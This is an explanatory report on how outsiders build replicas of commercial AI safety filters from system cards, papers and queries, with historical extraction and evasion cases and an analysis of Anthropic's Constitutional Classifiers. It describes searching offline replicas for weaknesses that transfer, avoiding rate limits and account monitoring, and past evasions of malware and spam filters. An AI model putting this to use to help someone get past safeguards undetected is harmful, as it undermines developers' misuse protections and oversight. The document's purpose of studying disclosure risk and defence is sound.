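# Building replicas of proprietary AI safeguards from public information

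## How AI developers guard their models, and what a replica is

Companies that sell access to large AI models try to stop those models from helping with serious harm, such as writing malware or making a pathogen more dangerous. They train the model to decline requests for such help, run separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for patterns of abuse. Together these layers make up the model's safety stack. Developers describe parts of it in usage policies, research papers and system cards, which are documents published with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. They usually keep other parts private, such as a filter's weights, training data and exact blocking threshold.

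A replica is an approximate copy of a developer's safeguard that an outsider builds without access to the original's weights or code. Papers also call it a proxy or a surrogate. If the replica allows and blocks roughly what the original does, an attacker can search it for weaknesses without the developer seeing, then try them on the original. Researchers call it transfer when an attack that works on the replica also works on the original.

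On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. He argued that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. He also disclosed that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found these filters "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

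This release pause depends on the filters. It is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which the same essay announces and which some coverage confuses with the pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the training delay is for security and alignment in general and that no specific incident prompted it. For at least one leading developer, then, the quality of a filter affects when a finished model is released, and anyone who could find that filter's gaps offline would undermine the protection the company is waiting for.

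### One request, from prompt to account review

Suppose someone asks a Claude model for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break in. This example uses Anthropic because its help pages describe what the user sees. Other developers' safeguards have similar parts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, lists model alignment, sandboxing (confining a model while staff test it), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

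An input filter checks the request first. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automated checks run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two of the company's stronger models, and cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. The filter can therefore flag a harmless question because of a document that came with it. If the filter flags the exploit request, the chat app by default reruns it on Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and shows the user a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked and not rerun on another model.

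A programmer who sends the same request through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model, learns more. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the reply as a formally successful response that has no content but includes a code marking it as a refusal, a short explanation and usually a category. The named categories cover cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other policy areas.

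Some interventions give the user no such sign. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering", in which a filter detects a possible request for spam or malware and the system can then change how the model answers by adding instructions to the hidden text that precedes the conversation. The user sees an ordinary reply, perhaps a less useful one, and can't be sure whether a filter acted.

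If the exploit request gets past the input filter, the model itself may decline with a polite refusal in plain text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists this separately from the filter's refusal code and from the error that the API returns when an input fails its validation or copyright checks. An outside observer who collects refusals can therefore often tell which layer produced each one, at least on this API.

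Once the model starts to answer, an output filter checks the text as it appears and can cut it off partway, leaving the user with a fragment. In the API, the fragment comes with the same refusal code, and Anthropic tells programmers to discard the partial text. If the programmer has set up a fallback, a weaker model may instead continue from where the first one stopped.

The last layer works after the conversation, and the user sees its effects only later, if at all, as a warning or a closed account. Anthropic uses more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model or its filters to drop their restrictions. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns across an account, since a series of requests can look harmless one by one. If the user reached Claude through another company's product, that company may be the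 one to act. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises these companies to warn, throttle or suspend repeat violators, and says they can pass on scrambled user IDs so that Anthropic can locate violations more precisely.

### Refusal training, guard models and thresholds

Refusal training changes the model itself. During fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, the developer rewards it for declining some requests and helping with others. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, not in a separate list of forbidden topics, and it can change unintentionally between versions.

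The biosecurity group SecureBio found a case of this while testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release. One of its tests asks a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers carry out. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this test even with the biological filters off. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. After hearing of the result, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused 100% of the requests with the filters off.

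All the variants with full production safeguards refused 100% of the time, because the filters caught what the model let through. From outside, the product would have looked equally safe before and after the repair. A replica trained on the product's visible refusals could not have learned about the weakness in the model beneath the filters.

A guard model is a separate model that checks prompts or answers to determine whether to block them. Anthropic's guard models are versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and several can run at once, each detecting one type of harm. For example, the Constitutional Classifiers in Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

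A guard model of this type typically gives each text x a score s(x), with higher scores meaning the text is more likely to be harmful. The system blocks x when s(x) ≥ t, where t is a chosen threshold. Lowering t catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and because harmful requests are rare, the blocked harmless requests can far outnumber the harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It then blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. This puts strong pressure on developers to keep t high, which is one reason some harmful requests still get through.

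One way to ease the trade-off is to use two filters in sequence. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a design in which a light classifier handles most conversations and passes doubtful ones to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. The company also developed probes, small classifiers that take the main model's internal states as input while it processes a text. Probes are hard to copy because those internal states never leave the developer's servers.

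The settings also differ by model, by subject and, to some extent, by customer. Opus 5 keeps roughly the same biology safeguards as its predecessor. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology and has stricter safeguards, which send some virology and toxicology questions to Opus 5. Anthropic says it is factoring account trust signals into its safeguards, and it runs verification programmes for defensive security work and for life-science organisations. A copy that receives only the text of a request has none of this information, and two accounts that send identical text may get different decisions.

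### White-box and black-box access

White-box access to a system means seeing its weights. Someone with this access can compute the score s(x) for any text and work out how a slight change to the text would change the score. Black-box access means seeing only the system's outputs, which for a filter are usually "allowed" or "refused", plus a category if the API supplies one.

Black-box and white-box access differ greatly in practice. If a filter's threshold is 0.60, two versions of a request that score 0.93 and 0.61 look identical to someone with black-box access, because the filter refuses both. Someone with white-box access can see that the second version is close to getting through, and so knows which direction to continue in. Ordinary customers have black-box access to a commercial safety stack. Invited testers sometimes get an intermediate level of access. For example, SecureBio could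 compare variants of one model with its filters on and off, which no customer can do.

The builder of a replica has white-box access to it, but can learn about the original from the replica's internals only as far as the two are similar.

### Three kinds of replica

Replicas differ in what the builder needs in order to make one.

- **Documents only.** The builder works from policies, system cards, papers and help pages, and has a publicly available model apply the rules they describe. The original's actual decisions play no part, so nothing corrects a misreading or fills in a rule that the developer left out.
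- **Documents and recorded refusals.** The builder adds decisions that other people have already published, for instance in research datasets or forum posts. These allow some checking. But the builder did not choose them, and they may come from an older model or from a layer other than the one under study.
- **Systematic querying.** The builder sends many requests to the live system, records what it does with each, and trains a model on the results. This is extraction. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques against AI that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, defines it in these terms: the attacker collects the target's outputs through its API and uses them as labels for a separate offline model.

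Strictly speaking, only replicas made from public documents, with or without refusals that others have recorded, use public information alone. Querying the developer's system produces new information, and the developer can log, limit and cut off the account and traffic involved. Even a few queries to test a finished replica go beyond public information.

Much of the research on copying models also relies on querying them, which makes it easy to overestimate how much published documents reveal. If a close copy took thousands of queries to train, it is evidence of what querying can reveal, but little evidence of whether the developer published too much. The remedies also differ, because a developer can slow extraction by monitoring its traffic but can't detect someone reading a system card that way.

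### Why people build them

A replica appeals to attackers mostly because the live system penalises failed attempts. On Anthropic's API, every refused request still counts against the account's rate limit. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. As of September 2026, these charges apply to the categories for biology, competing AI models and extraction of reasoning, where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for cyber requests that it blocks before any output, presumably because too many legitimate customers would end up paying. Repeated attempts also leave a record for the offline classifiers to examine, and enough of them can get the account banned. Anthropic has defences against fraudulent accounts too, so a banned user cannot count on being able to open another.

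An attacker who runs a copy on their own computer avoids these obstacles. Only the hardware limits the number of tries, nobody can ban them, and they can see from the copy's internal scores which failed attempts came close. MITRE therefore treats a close replica as a resource for preparing an attack, for example for crafting inputs that evade the original. The developer can't see this preparation, but has a chance to notice the first attempt on the real system.

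A developer that has the original filter can still use a replica to measure how much its publications reveal. A safety team can give some of its staff only what the company has published, have them build a copy, and then check privately how many of the copy's weaknesses exist in the real filter. The team can also run this exercise on a draft system card before releasing it.

Outside researchers build copies because they often have nothing better to study. Their test traffic can look much like an attack to a monitoring system, and they can lose their accounts as a result. Commercial filters also change, so a result may be impossible to repeat a month later, while a copy stays the same and other groups can examine it. Anthropic's verification programmes give approved users fewer restrictions on the models but don't show them how the filter scores a request. Pre-release testing like SecureBio's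 goes further, but it requires an invitation from the developer.

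## Earlier cases of secret filters and models rebuilt from outside

Between July 2019 and April 2020, researchers defeated or rebuilt four kinds of AI system whose owners kept important details private: an antivirus product, a spam filter, three online translation services and a language model. MITRE includes all of these cases in its catalogue of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020). It classifies each as an "exercise" rather than an "incident" because the researchers were demonstrating a weakness, not exploiting it for gain.

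### Cylance's antivirus product

CylancePROTECT used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. Cylance, which BlackBerry had acquired by July 2019, kept private both the network and the list of file properties it took as input. That month, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to make most malware pass as harmless. Its report, *Cylance, I Kill You!*, gives an unusually open account of where each piece of knowledge came from.

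The researchers got some of their information from patent filings and public talks. One talk described the engine as an "ensemble", meaning a group of models. When they later went through the product's code, they found a component with that word in its name, which turned out to load the model. This is the clearest use of these sources in their account.

Nearly everything else came from the product, which ran on customers' own computers. With detailed logging switched on, it recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. The model was in an encrypted file that shipped with the software, and the key was in the code. The researchers also found that they could run Cylance's own scoring engine from a small program they had written, which let them test files in private as often as they liked. They didn't need a replica because they had white-box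 access to the original. They described themselves as "not AI experts", though they had long experience of bypassing similar security products.

The network took in about 7,000 properties of a file, many of which depended on the text strings in it. Cylance had also added a short list of exceptions for particular programs, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed correctly that the main network would favour strings from that game too. Adding such strings to the end of a file doesn't change what the program does, but it raised one password-stealing tool's score from −852 to +999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware types of May 2019. Its strongest version also worked on 88.54% of 384 other malicious files.

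ATLAS's record of the case seems to misidentify the weakness. *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of that record, attributes the bypass to the exception list, which could override the main network. But Skylight dropped the idea of imitating a listed program because a match depended on thousands of properties. It used the list only as a clue to a bias in the main network, and it needed the model file to get that clue.

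The success rate is also disputed. CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85% in its advisory *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), but adds that Cylance's internal tests found 50%. The advisory doesn't explain the gap, which could come from testing different malware samples. It describes the effort required of an attacker as low at either rate.

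*Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) criticized Skylight for not warning the company before publishing. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that it was universal. It said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and that it had already fixed its cloud scoring. The company added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some properties carried too much weight, and removed the properties that were easiest to manipulate.

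The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade detection by manipulating the remaining properties. It based this on an analogy with image recognition and knew of no public evidence on whether files are harder to manipulate than images. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not check this.

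### Proofpoint's spam scores

Proofpoint sells email filtering to organisations. It did not publish the model that its spam engine, MLX, used to score a message from its words. But the product wrote scores into email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see, so that customers could follow how it had rated their mail. Outsiders could also see the scores if they emailed a nonexistent address and the customer's mail server returned the headers with the bounced message.

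Researchers at Silent Break Security used these scores to build a copy, which they presented in September 2019. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, they collected emails with their scores, chose the score that seemed to reflect how safe a message was overall, and trained a neural network to predict it from the words. The score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail. They then used the copy to find words that raised or lowered the predicted score, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the live system scored favourably.

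The scores made unusually good labels for extraction because they held detail that a bare refusal hides. However, the ATLAS record contains no success rate and no figure for how closely the copy matched the original. *CVE-2019-20634*, MITRE's entry for the flaw in the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that rating but disputed how useful the copy was. The company replied that most customers combine MLX with a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old scores would not match it. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. The researchers had copied an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam, and MLX had no part in detecting viruses.

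These objections narrow the researchers' result without contradicting it. A good interim score doesn't guarantee that an email reaches an inbox, and there is no public count of delivered emails. An interim score can still help an attacker if it tends to track the final decision, which is presumably why the researchers picked one related to the others. Proofpoint also listed every version of its Email Protection product as affected. It advised customers to reject mail for nonexistent addresses before it could bounce, and told them they could remove the scores from the headers without losing protection.

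### Three translation services

The translation case has the best measurements of the four, although translation services aren't safeguards. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the English-to-German systems of Google, Bing and Systran. The companies kept their architectures and training data private, and their services returned translations but no probabilities. The researchers had a standard published architecture, public collections of sentences, and access to the services.

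They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a model on the German translations. They calculated that the data would cost $12,803 through Google's paid interface and $6,000 through Bing's. Collecting it automatically from a free web page would have cost about $10. These figures exclude the cost of training.

The copies scored about as well as the originals on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with a human reference translation. On news text, Google scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5, Bing 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran 27.8 and its copy 27.6. On transcripts of talks, which the researchers had not used for training, the copies scored within 0.9 points of the originals. A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English system scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for the original.

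A copy can match its original in quality and still behave differently, so the researchers also compared each copy's output directly with its original's. The overlap was between 65.6 and 69.0 BLEU. In a smaller German-to-English experiment, the overlap between two models trained on identical data from different random starting points was only 62.1. The copies had evidently learned some of each service's particular patterns, but much of the wording still differed.

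The researchers then searched the copies for inputs that caused bad translations. One attack changed a few words so that a chosen word in the output flipped to its opposite, and another produced gibberish that the system translated as a threat or an insult. The attacks worked on the copies for 77% to 91% of the test sentences, and 11% to 23% of those successes also worked on the real service. Multiplying the two rates for the word-flipping attack on Google gives an overall success rate of about 19%.

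Some attacks carried over much better. The researchers found one phrase that, when added to a text, made Bing drop the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test inputs. A single average transfer rate would hide this difference between attacks fitted to one sentence and attacks optimised to work on any sentence.

The most useful evidence of what public information alone can reveal comes from a control experiment. The researchers trained another model on a public set of human translations, without output from any of the services, and developed attacks against it. Those attacks worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks developed on the copy trained on Google's answers. A similar model built without queries was therefore still of some use to an attacker.

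The team reported the weaknesses to all three companies and sent them a proposed defence. The paper records no reply.

### GPT-2, rebuilt while OpenAI held it back

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, in 2019, and at first withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for impersonation, fake news and spam. It published a technical description and released smaller versions in stages. By August 2019 the largest released version had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, compared with 1.5 billion in the full version. OpenAI still kept the full version's weights private, along with the training data and most details of how it had cleaned that data.

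That month a group at Brown University released its own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the two lead researchers were master's students with no earlier experience in language modelling. The group started from the open code of Grover, a similar model from another group, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had described in its paper how it chose training text by following links that Reddit users had voted up, so the group gathered a comparable collection. They prepared the text with a tool that OpenAI had released alongside the small models. Google provided the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000.

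The missing details affected the data. The group had to invent its own cleaning rules, and when OpenAI later published a sample of its documents, their lengths showed that the two collections had different cut-offs. The resulting model still had similar perplexity to OpenAI's, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, on most test sets. The students wrote to OpenAI's researchers several times to clarify details but reported no success.

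Such comparisons need care, as a second attempt from the same year shows. The builder of this other GPT-2 copy acknowledged in *Addendum* that it was not identical to OpenAI's model because details were missing, and that the published evaluation was faulty because training and test data had mixed. This kind of work has also become much cheaper. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for about $20, though that version is only about a twelfth the size of the one OpenAI held back.

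### What published documents contributed

GPT-2 is the only one of the four that outsiders rebuilt mainly from publications, and it was a language model, not a defence. The documents had less to supply for a language model, because a copy is useful if it writes about as well as the original, even if it never produces the same sentence. An attacker who copies a filter needs the copy to make the same mistakes as the original, and a paper on how a company trained its filter won't list those. In the Cylance case, documents helped the researchers navigate the code, but they found the weakness in the model file. Outsiders trained the copies of Proofpoint's engine and the translation services on those systems' scores and outputs.

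ATLAS nevertheless treats published information as a risk in itself. *Create Proxy AI Model*, an ATLAS entry reprinted in MITRE's sister catalogue D3FEND, lists three ways to get a stand-in for a private model: training one on representative data, replicating the target through its interface, or using an existing public model. As a countermeasure, MITRE advises organisations to limit what they release about the AI in their products, including data, algorithms and architectures. It also suggests withholding researchers' names and department structures, because an attacker might infer technical details from them.

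There is little evidence for this advice. PromptRiskDB's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* reproduces the entry on stand-ins that attackers build from data, architectures and public models, and its only case study is GPT-2. MITRE also recommends withholding confidence scores or making them less precise. That recommendation has much more direct support, because exposed scores made the Proofpoint copy possible.

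ATLAS also overstates how well attacks transfer, judging by the translation results. MITRE D3FEND's *Black-Box Transfer* says that an attack that works on a close enough stand-in is likely to work on the target. Wallace's copies were close by any ordinary standard, but most of the attacks on individual sentences still failed on the real services.

In two further exercises in the catalogue, testers got past a defence without white-box access. In one, a team at Palo Alto Networks tested the company's own detector for web traffic between malware and its controllers. According to PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, the team built a stand-in from a public research paper and about 60 million traffic records. The stand-in caught roughly 99% of malicious traffic, with a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. Altered samples then passed the real detector, which rated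 them harmless with more than 80% confidence.

The testers who copied this filter relied on more than the publication. They worked for the vendor and knew that their data resembled the production model's training data, which an outsider could only have guessed. They also queried the real detector and adjusted their samples until the samples got past it.

In the second exercise, researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware models without seeing its weights, and most of their altered files escaped detection. According to MITRE's summary, knowing the features, meaning the properties of a file that the model takes as input, was enough. A patent or a paper could list these features. In the setting they studied, though, the customer's computer extracts the features before sending them to the company, so an attacker could also learn them from the software.

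### Language models as reverse engineers

Taking a product apart, as Skylight did, used to require scarce skill and a lot of patience. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, published in May by the security firm TrustedSec, argues that language models have removed much of the need for both. The firm examined five commercial products that protect individual computers. A model mapped the code, summarised it and compared versions, while a person checked the output and made the judgement calls. Work that had taken skilled reverse engineers weeks now took days. The same approach worked on other vendors' products with little adjustment.

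Elze explains that these products have to make some decisions on the customer's machine, so the rules, thresholds and models behind those decisions must be there too. Encryption and complexity delayed attackers, but only as "temporary friction". Vendors can use the same tools on their own products, and they have the advantage of the source code. Elze still expects attackers to stay ahead, because they can use a finding within days, while a vendor needs weeks or months to test a fix and deliver it to every customer.

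This is a account by a security firm of its own work, and the firm has some interest in the threat looking large. Elze does not name the products or give hours, costs or the number of bypasses found. Skylight's team took a product apart in 2019 without such help, but it already had the experience that Elze describes as less necessary now. "Weeks" and "days" are too imprecise to show how much time was saved, or how much of that saving an attacker less skilled than TrustedSec's staff would see.

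The argument also depends on the attacker having a copy of the software. Anthropic and OpenAI run the filters for their hosted models on their own servers, and customers receive no model file, detailed log or numerical score. A language model therefore can't take the filter apart, but it can help the attacker read what the developer has published and sort the refusals that the live system returns.

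## What system cards, policies and papers reveal about a safeguard

Someone who wants to copy a hosted model's filters has to start from what the developer has written about them. System cards and usage policies mostly help them work out which subjects the developer restricts and how strictly. Research papers are much more detailed and explain how a filter works and how the developer trained it.

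### System cards and release announcements

A system card shows which of a model's abilities the developer considers dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the July models Sol (the flagship), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (the fastest). OpenAI treats all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rank dangerous abilities. It adapted the safeguards to each model. An outsider can infer that requests in these two areas probably face the strictest checks and that a copy of Sol's safeguards may not match Luna's.

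OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement from September 1, describes the layers of safeguards around its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI combines the model's trained refusals with system-level classifiers and also looks for abuse offline. Since GPT-5.6, some of the classifiers have taken the model's activations, or internal states, as input. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitoring covers more context. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an account higher risk or give any thresholds.

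The announcement reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, so the figure probably doesn't count additional requests that the classifiers would have blocked. It is also an average over tests that the announcement doesn't describe. An attacker can learn that about one request in twelve got past the refusals, but not which kinds of request did.

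OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that, compared with Sol, Astra handles difficult requests from real traffic and human testers more safely, with fewer unnecessary refusals, and applies the limits for users under 18 more consistently. The right answer to a given text can therefore depend on the user's age and the account's risk rating.

### Usage policies and model specifications

A usage policy lists what customers must not do. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on November 20, people who break the rules or bypass the safeguards may lose access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists uses the company may prohibit, including harassment, terrorism, weapons development, destruction of property or systems, and attempts to bypass its safeguards. To find violations, OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching,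 which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known ones. Trained reviewers then assess what these tools flag.

A replica built from such a list would block far too much. The filters that interrupt a conversation may cover only a few subjects, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. The policy governs people's conduct, and the company can enforce much of it later by reviewing accounts.

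An outsider also can't infer how the system will respond to a use just from knowing that it is forbidden. SC Media quotes OpenAI as saying that it may block the output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. The company considers severity, repeat behaviour and its legal obligations when deciding on enforcement.

Developers also publish documents on how the model itself should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These help an outsider predict the refusals that come from training, but they don't describe the separate filters. Anthropic also uses "constitution" for a different document, which contains the rules behind its Constitutional Classifiers. Those rules sort subjects into allowed and forbidden ones so that a guard model can learn the difference.

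### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic turned plain-language rules into a working filter. The rules are divided into a forbidden list and an allowed list. In the chemical weapons example, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The allowed list matters because a filter trained only on forbidden subjects tends to refuse too much.

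The team then used a "helpful-only" language model, which has no training to refuse, to write the training examples: requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals.

Next, the team varied the examples so the filter would recognise the same content in unfamiliar forms. It translated and paraphrased them, changed the instructions around them and applied known jailbreak techniques. It also had a model produce new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To limit false alarms, it added a large pool of harmless text, none of which came from customers' conversations.

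Finally, the team fine-tuned two copies of Claude on this material, one to check inputs and one to check outputs. The output filter has the harder task, because it must judge an answer before the answer is complete. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After each token t (a word or part of one), the filter estimates the probability p(t) that the full answer will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises

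λ · L + Σ B(y, p(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens and B is a penalty that grows as p(t) moves away from the correct label. L is the usual loss for predicting the next token, included with weight λ to stabilise the training. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as p(t) exceeds the threshold.

The team also explains how it chose the thresholds for its second set of experiments. It tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals than the unfiltered model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An outsider can repeat this procedure, but the resulting thresholds will only suit the outsider's own filters, because a threshold of 0.60 on one filter's scale has no fixed equivalent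 on another's.

### Results for the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and it's easy to combine their best results by mistake. Human testers attacked one of them, a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom it estimates 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) on ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports included answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives.

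The testers knew the system's architecture, so this is some evidence that a general description of the design doesn't make a universal attack easy to find. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

The well-known reduction in jailbreaks comes from the second system, which Anthropic tested automatically on questions about chemical weapons. The success rate fell from 86% without the filters to less than 5% with them, which Anthropic later specified as 4.4%. The tests included 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques the team had kept out of the filter's training. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

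The 86% is high partly because the team removed test prompts that had failed even against a model with no safety training. Prompts sampled from the human testers succeeded only about 14% of the time against a safety-trained model without filters, and 0.5% of the time with the prototype's two filters added. Many of those testers had reworded their questions to get past the filters, which probably made the answers less harmful too. An attacker therefore can't treat 4.4% as the chance that their own attempt will work.

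Anthropic also says that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreaks in their bug bounty, so Anthropic is presumably describing a later one.

One weakness in the prototype came from a programming error rather than from the rules or the training. Users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. A replica built from the paper's description of the filter would not have contained this flaw.

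### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier filters. One scattered a harmful request through harmless material. The other disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that didn't have access to the question. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the team looked for more efficient designs.

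The final design starts with a probe that monitors all traffic. Its basic formula is p = σ(w · a + b), where a is the list of the main model's activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

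final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1. The final score is 0.65, so with a hypothetical threshold of 0.5 the system blocks the exchange. The classifier alone, or a perfect copy of it, would have let the exchange through.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

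| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Cost, with the older design as 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters (older design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final design) | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

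The final design uses 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the older design. Anthropic says it uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, a trial in which a new system processes real traffic without affecting what users see. It covered a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But in the newer paper's comparison, the older design's refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs had slightly lower rates than the final one. In the paper, the 0.05% also includes correct refusals, whereas Anthropic's summary applies it to harmless requests.

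Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours, and no attack produced answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. This is encouraging, but 198,000 attempts would have turned up only about four weaknesses at the older design's rate, so finding one could partly be luck. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

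### What the two papers leave out

Sharma and colleagues state in a footnote that they omitted some details for security. Their appendices still contain the rules and the prompt templates from the experiments, and the main text covers the base models and the training method. Cunningham and colleagues add the weights for combining the two scores and the share of traffic that the probe passes on, about 5.5%.

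Neither paper provides the following:

- the full rules that Anthropic uses in production
- the training examples
- the weights of the classifiers or the probe
- the production thresholds

The thresholds are probably the least damaging of these omissions for an outsider. Anyone with a similar filter and a large set of ordinary conversations can adjust the filter until it refuses 0.05% of them. But the original and the copy could still refuse largely different requests, even though each would refuse 500 out of a million.

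To rebuild the probe from its formula, an outsider would also need w, b and Sonnet 4.5's activations. The experiments suggest that a copy of the text classifier can't make up for a missing probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore caught attacks that a text classifier alone missed.

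Published details also go out of date. The figures are for a filter Anthropic tested on Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, and the company has since released more capable models with different safeguards.

### OpenAI's description of November 2026

OpenAI published its overview of frontier risk on November 18, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the overview covers three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, examines alerts from internal use and has outside parties test the protections against misuse.

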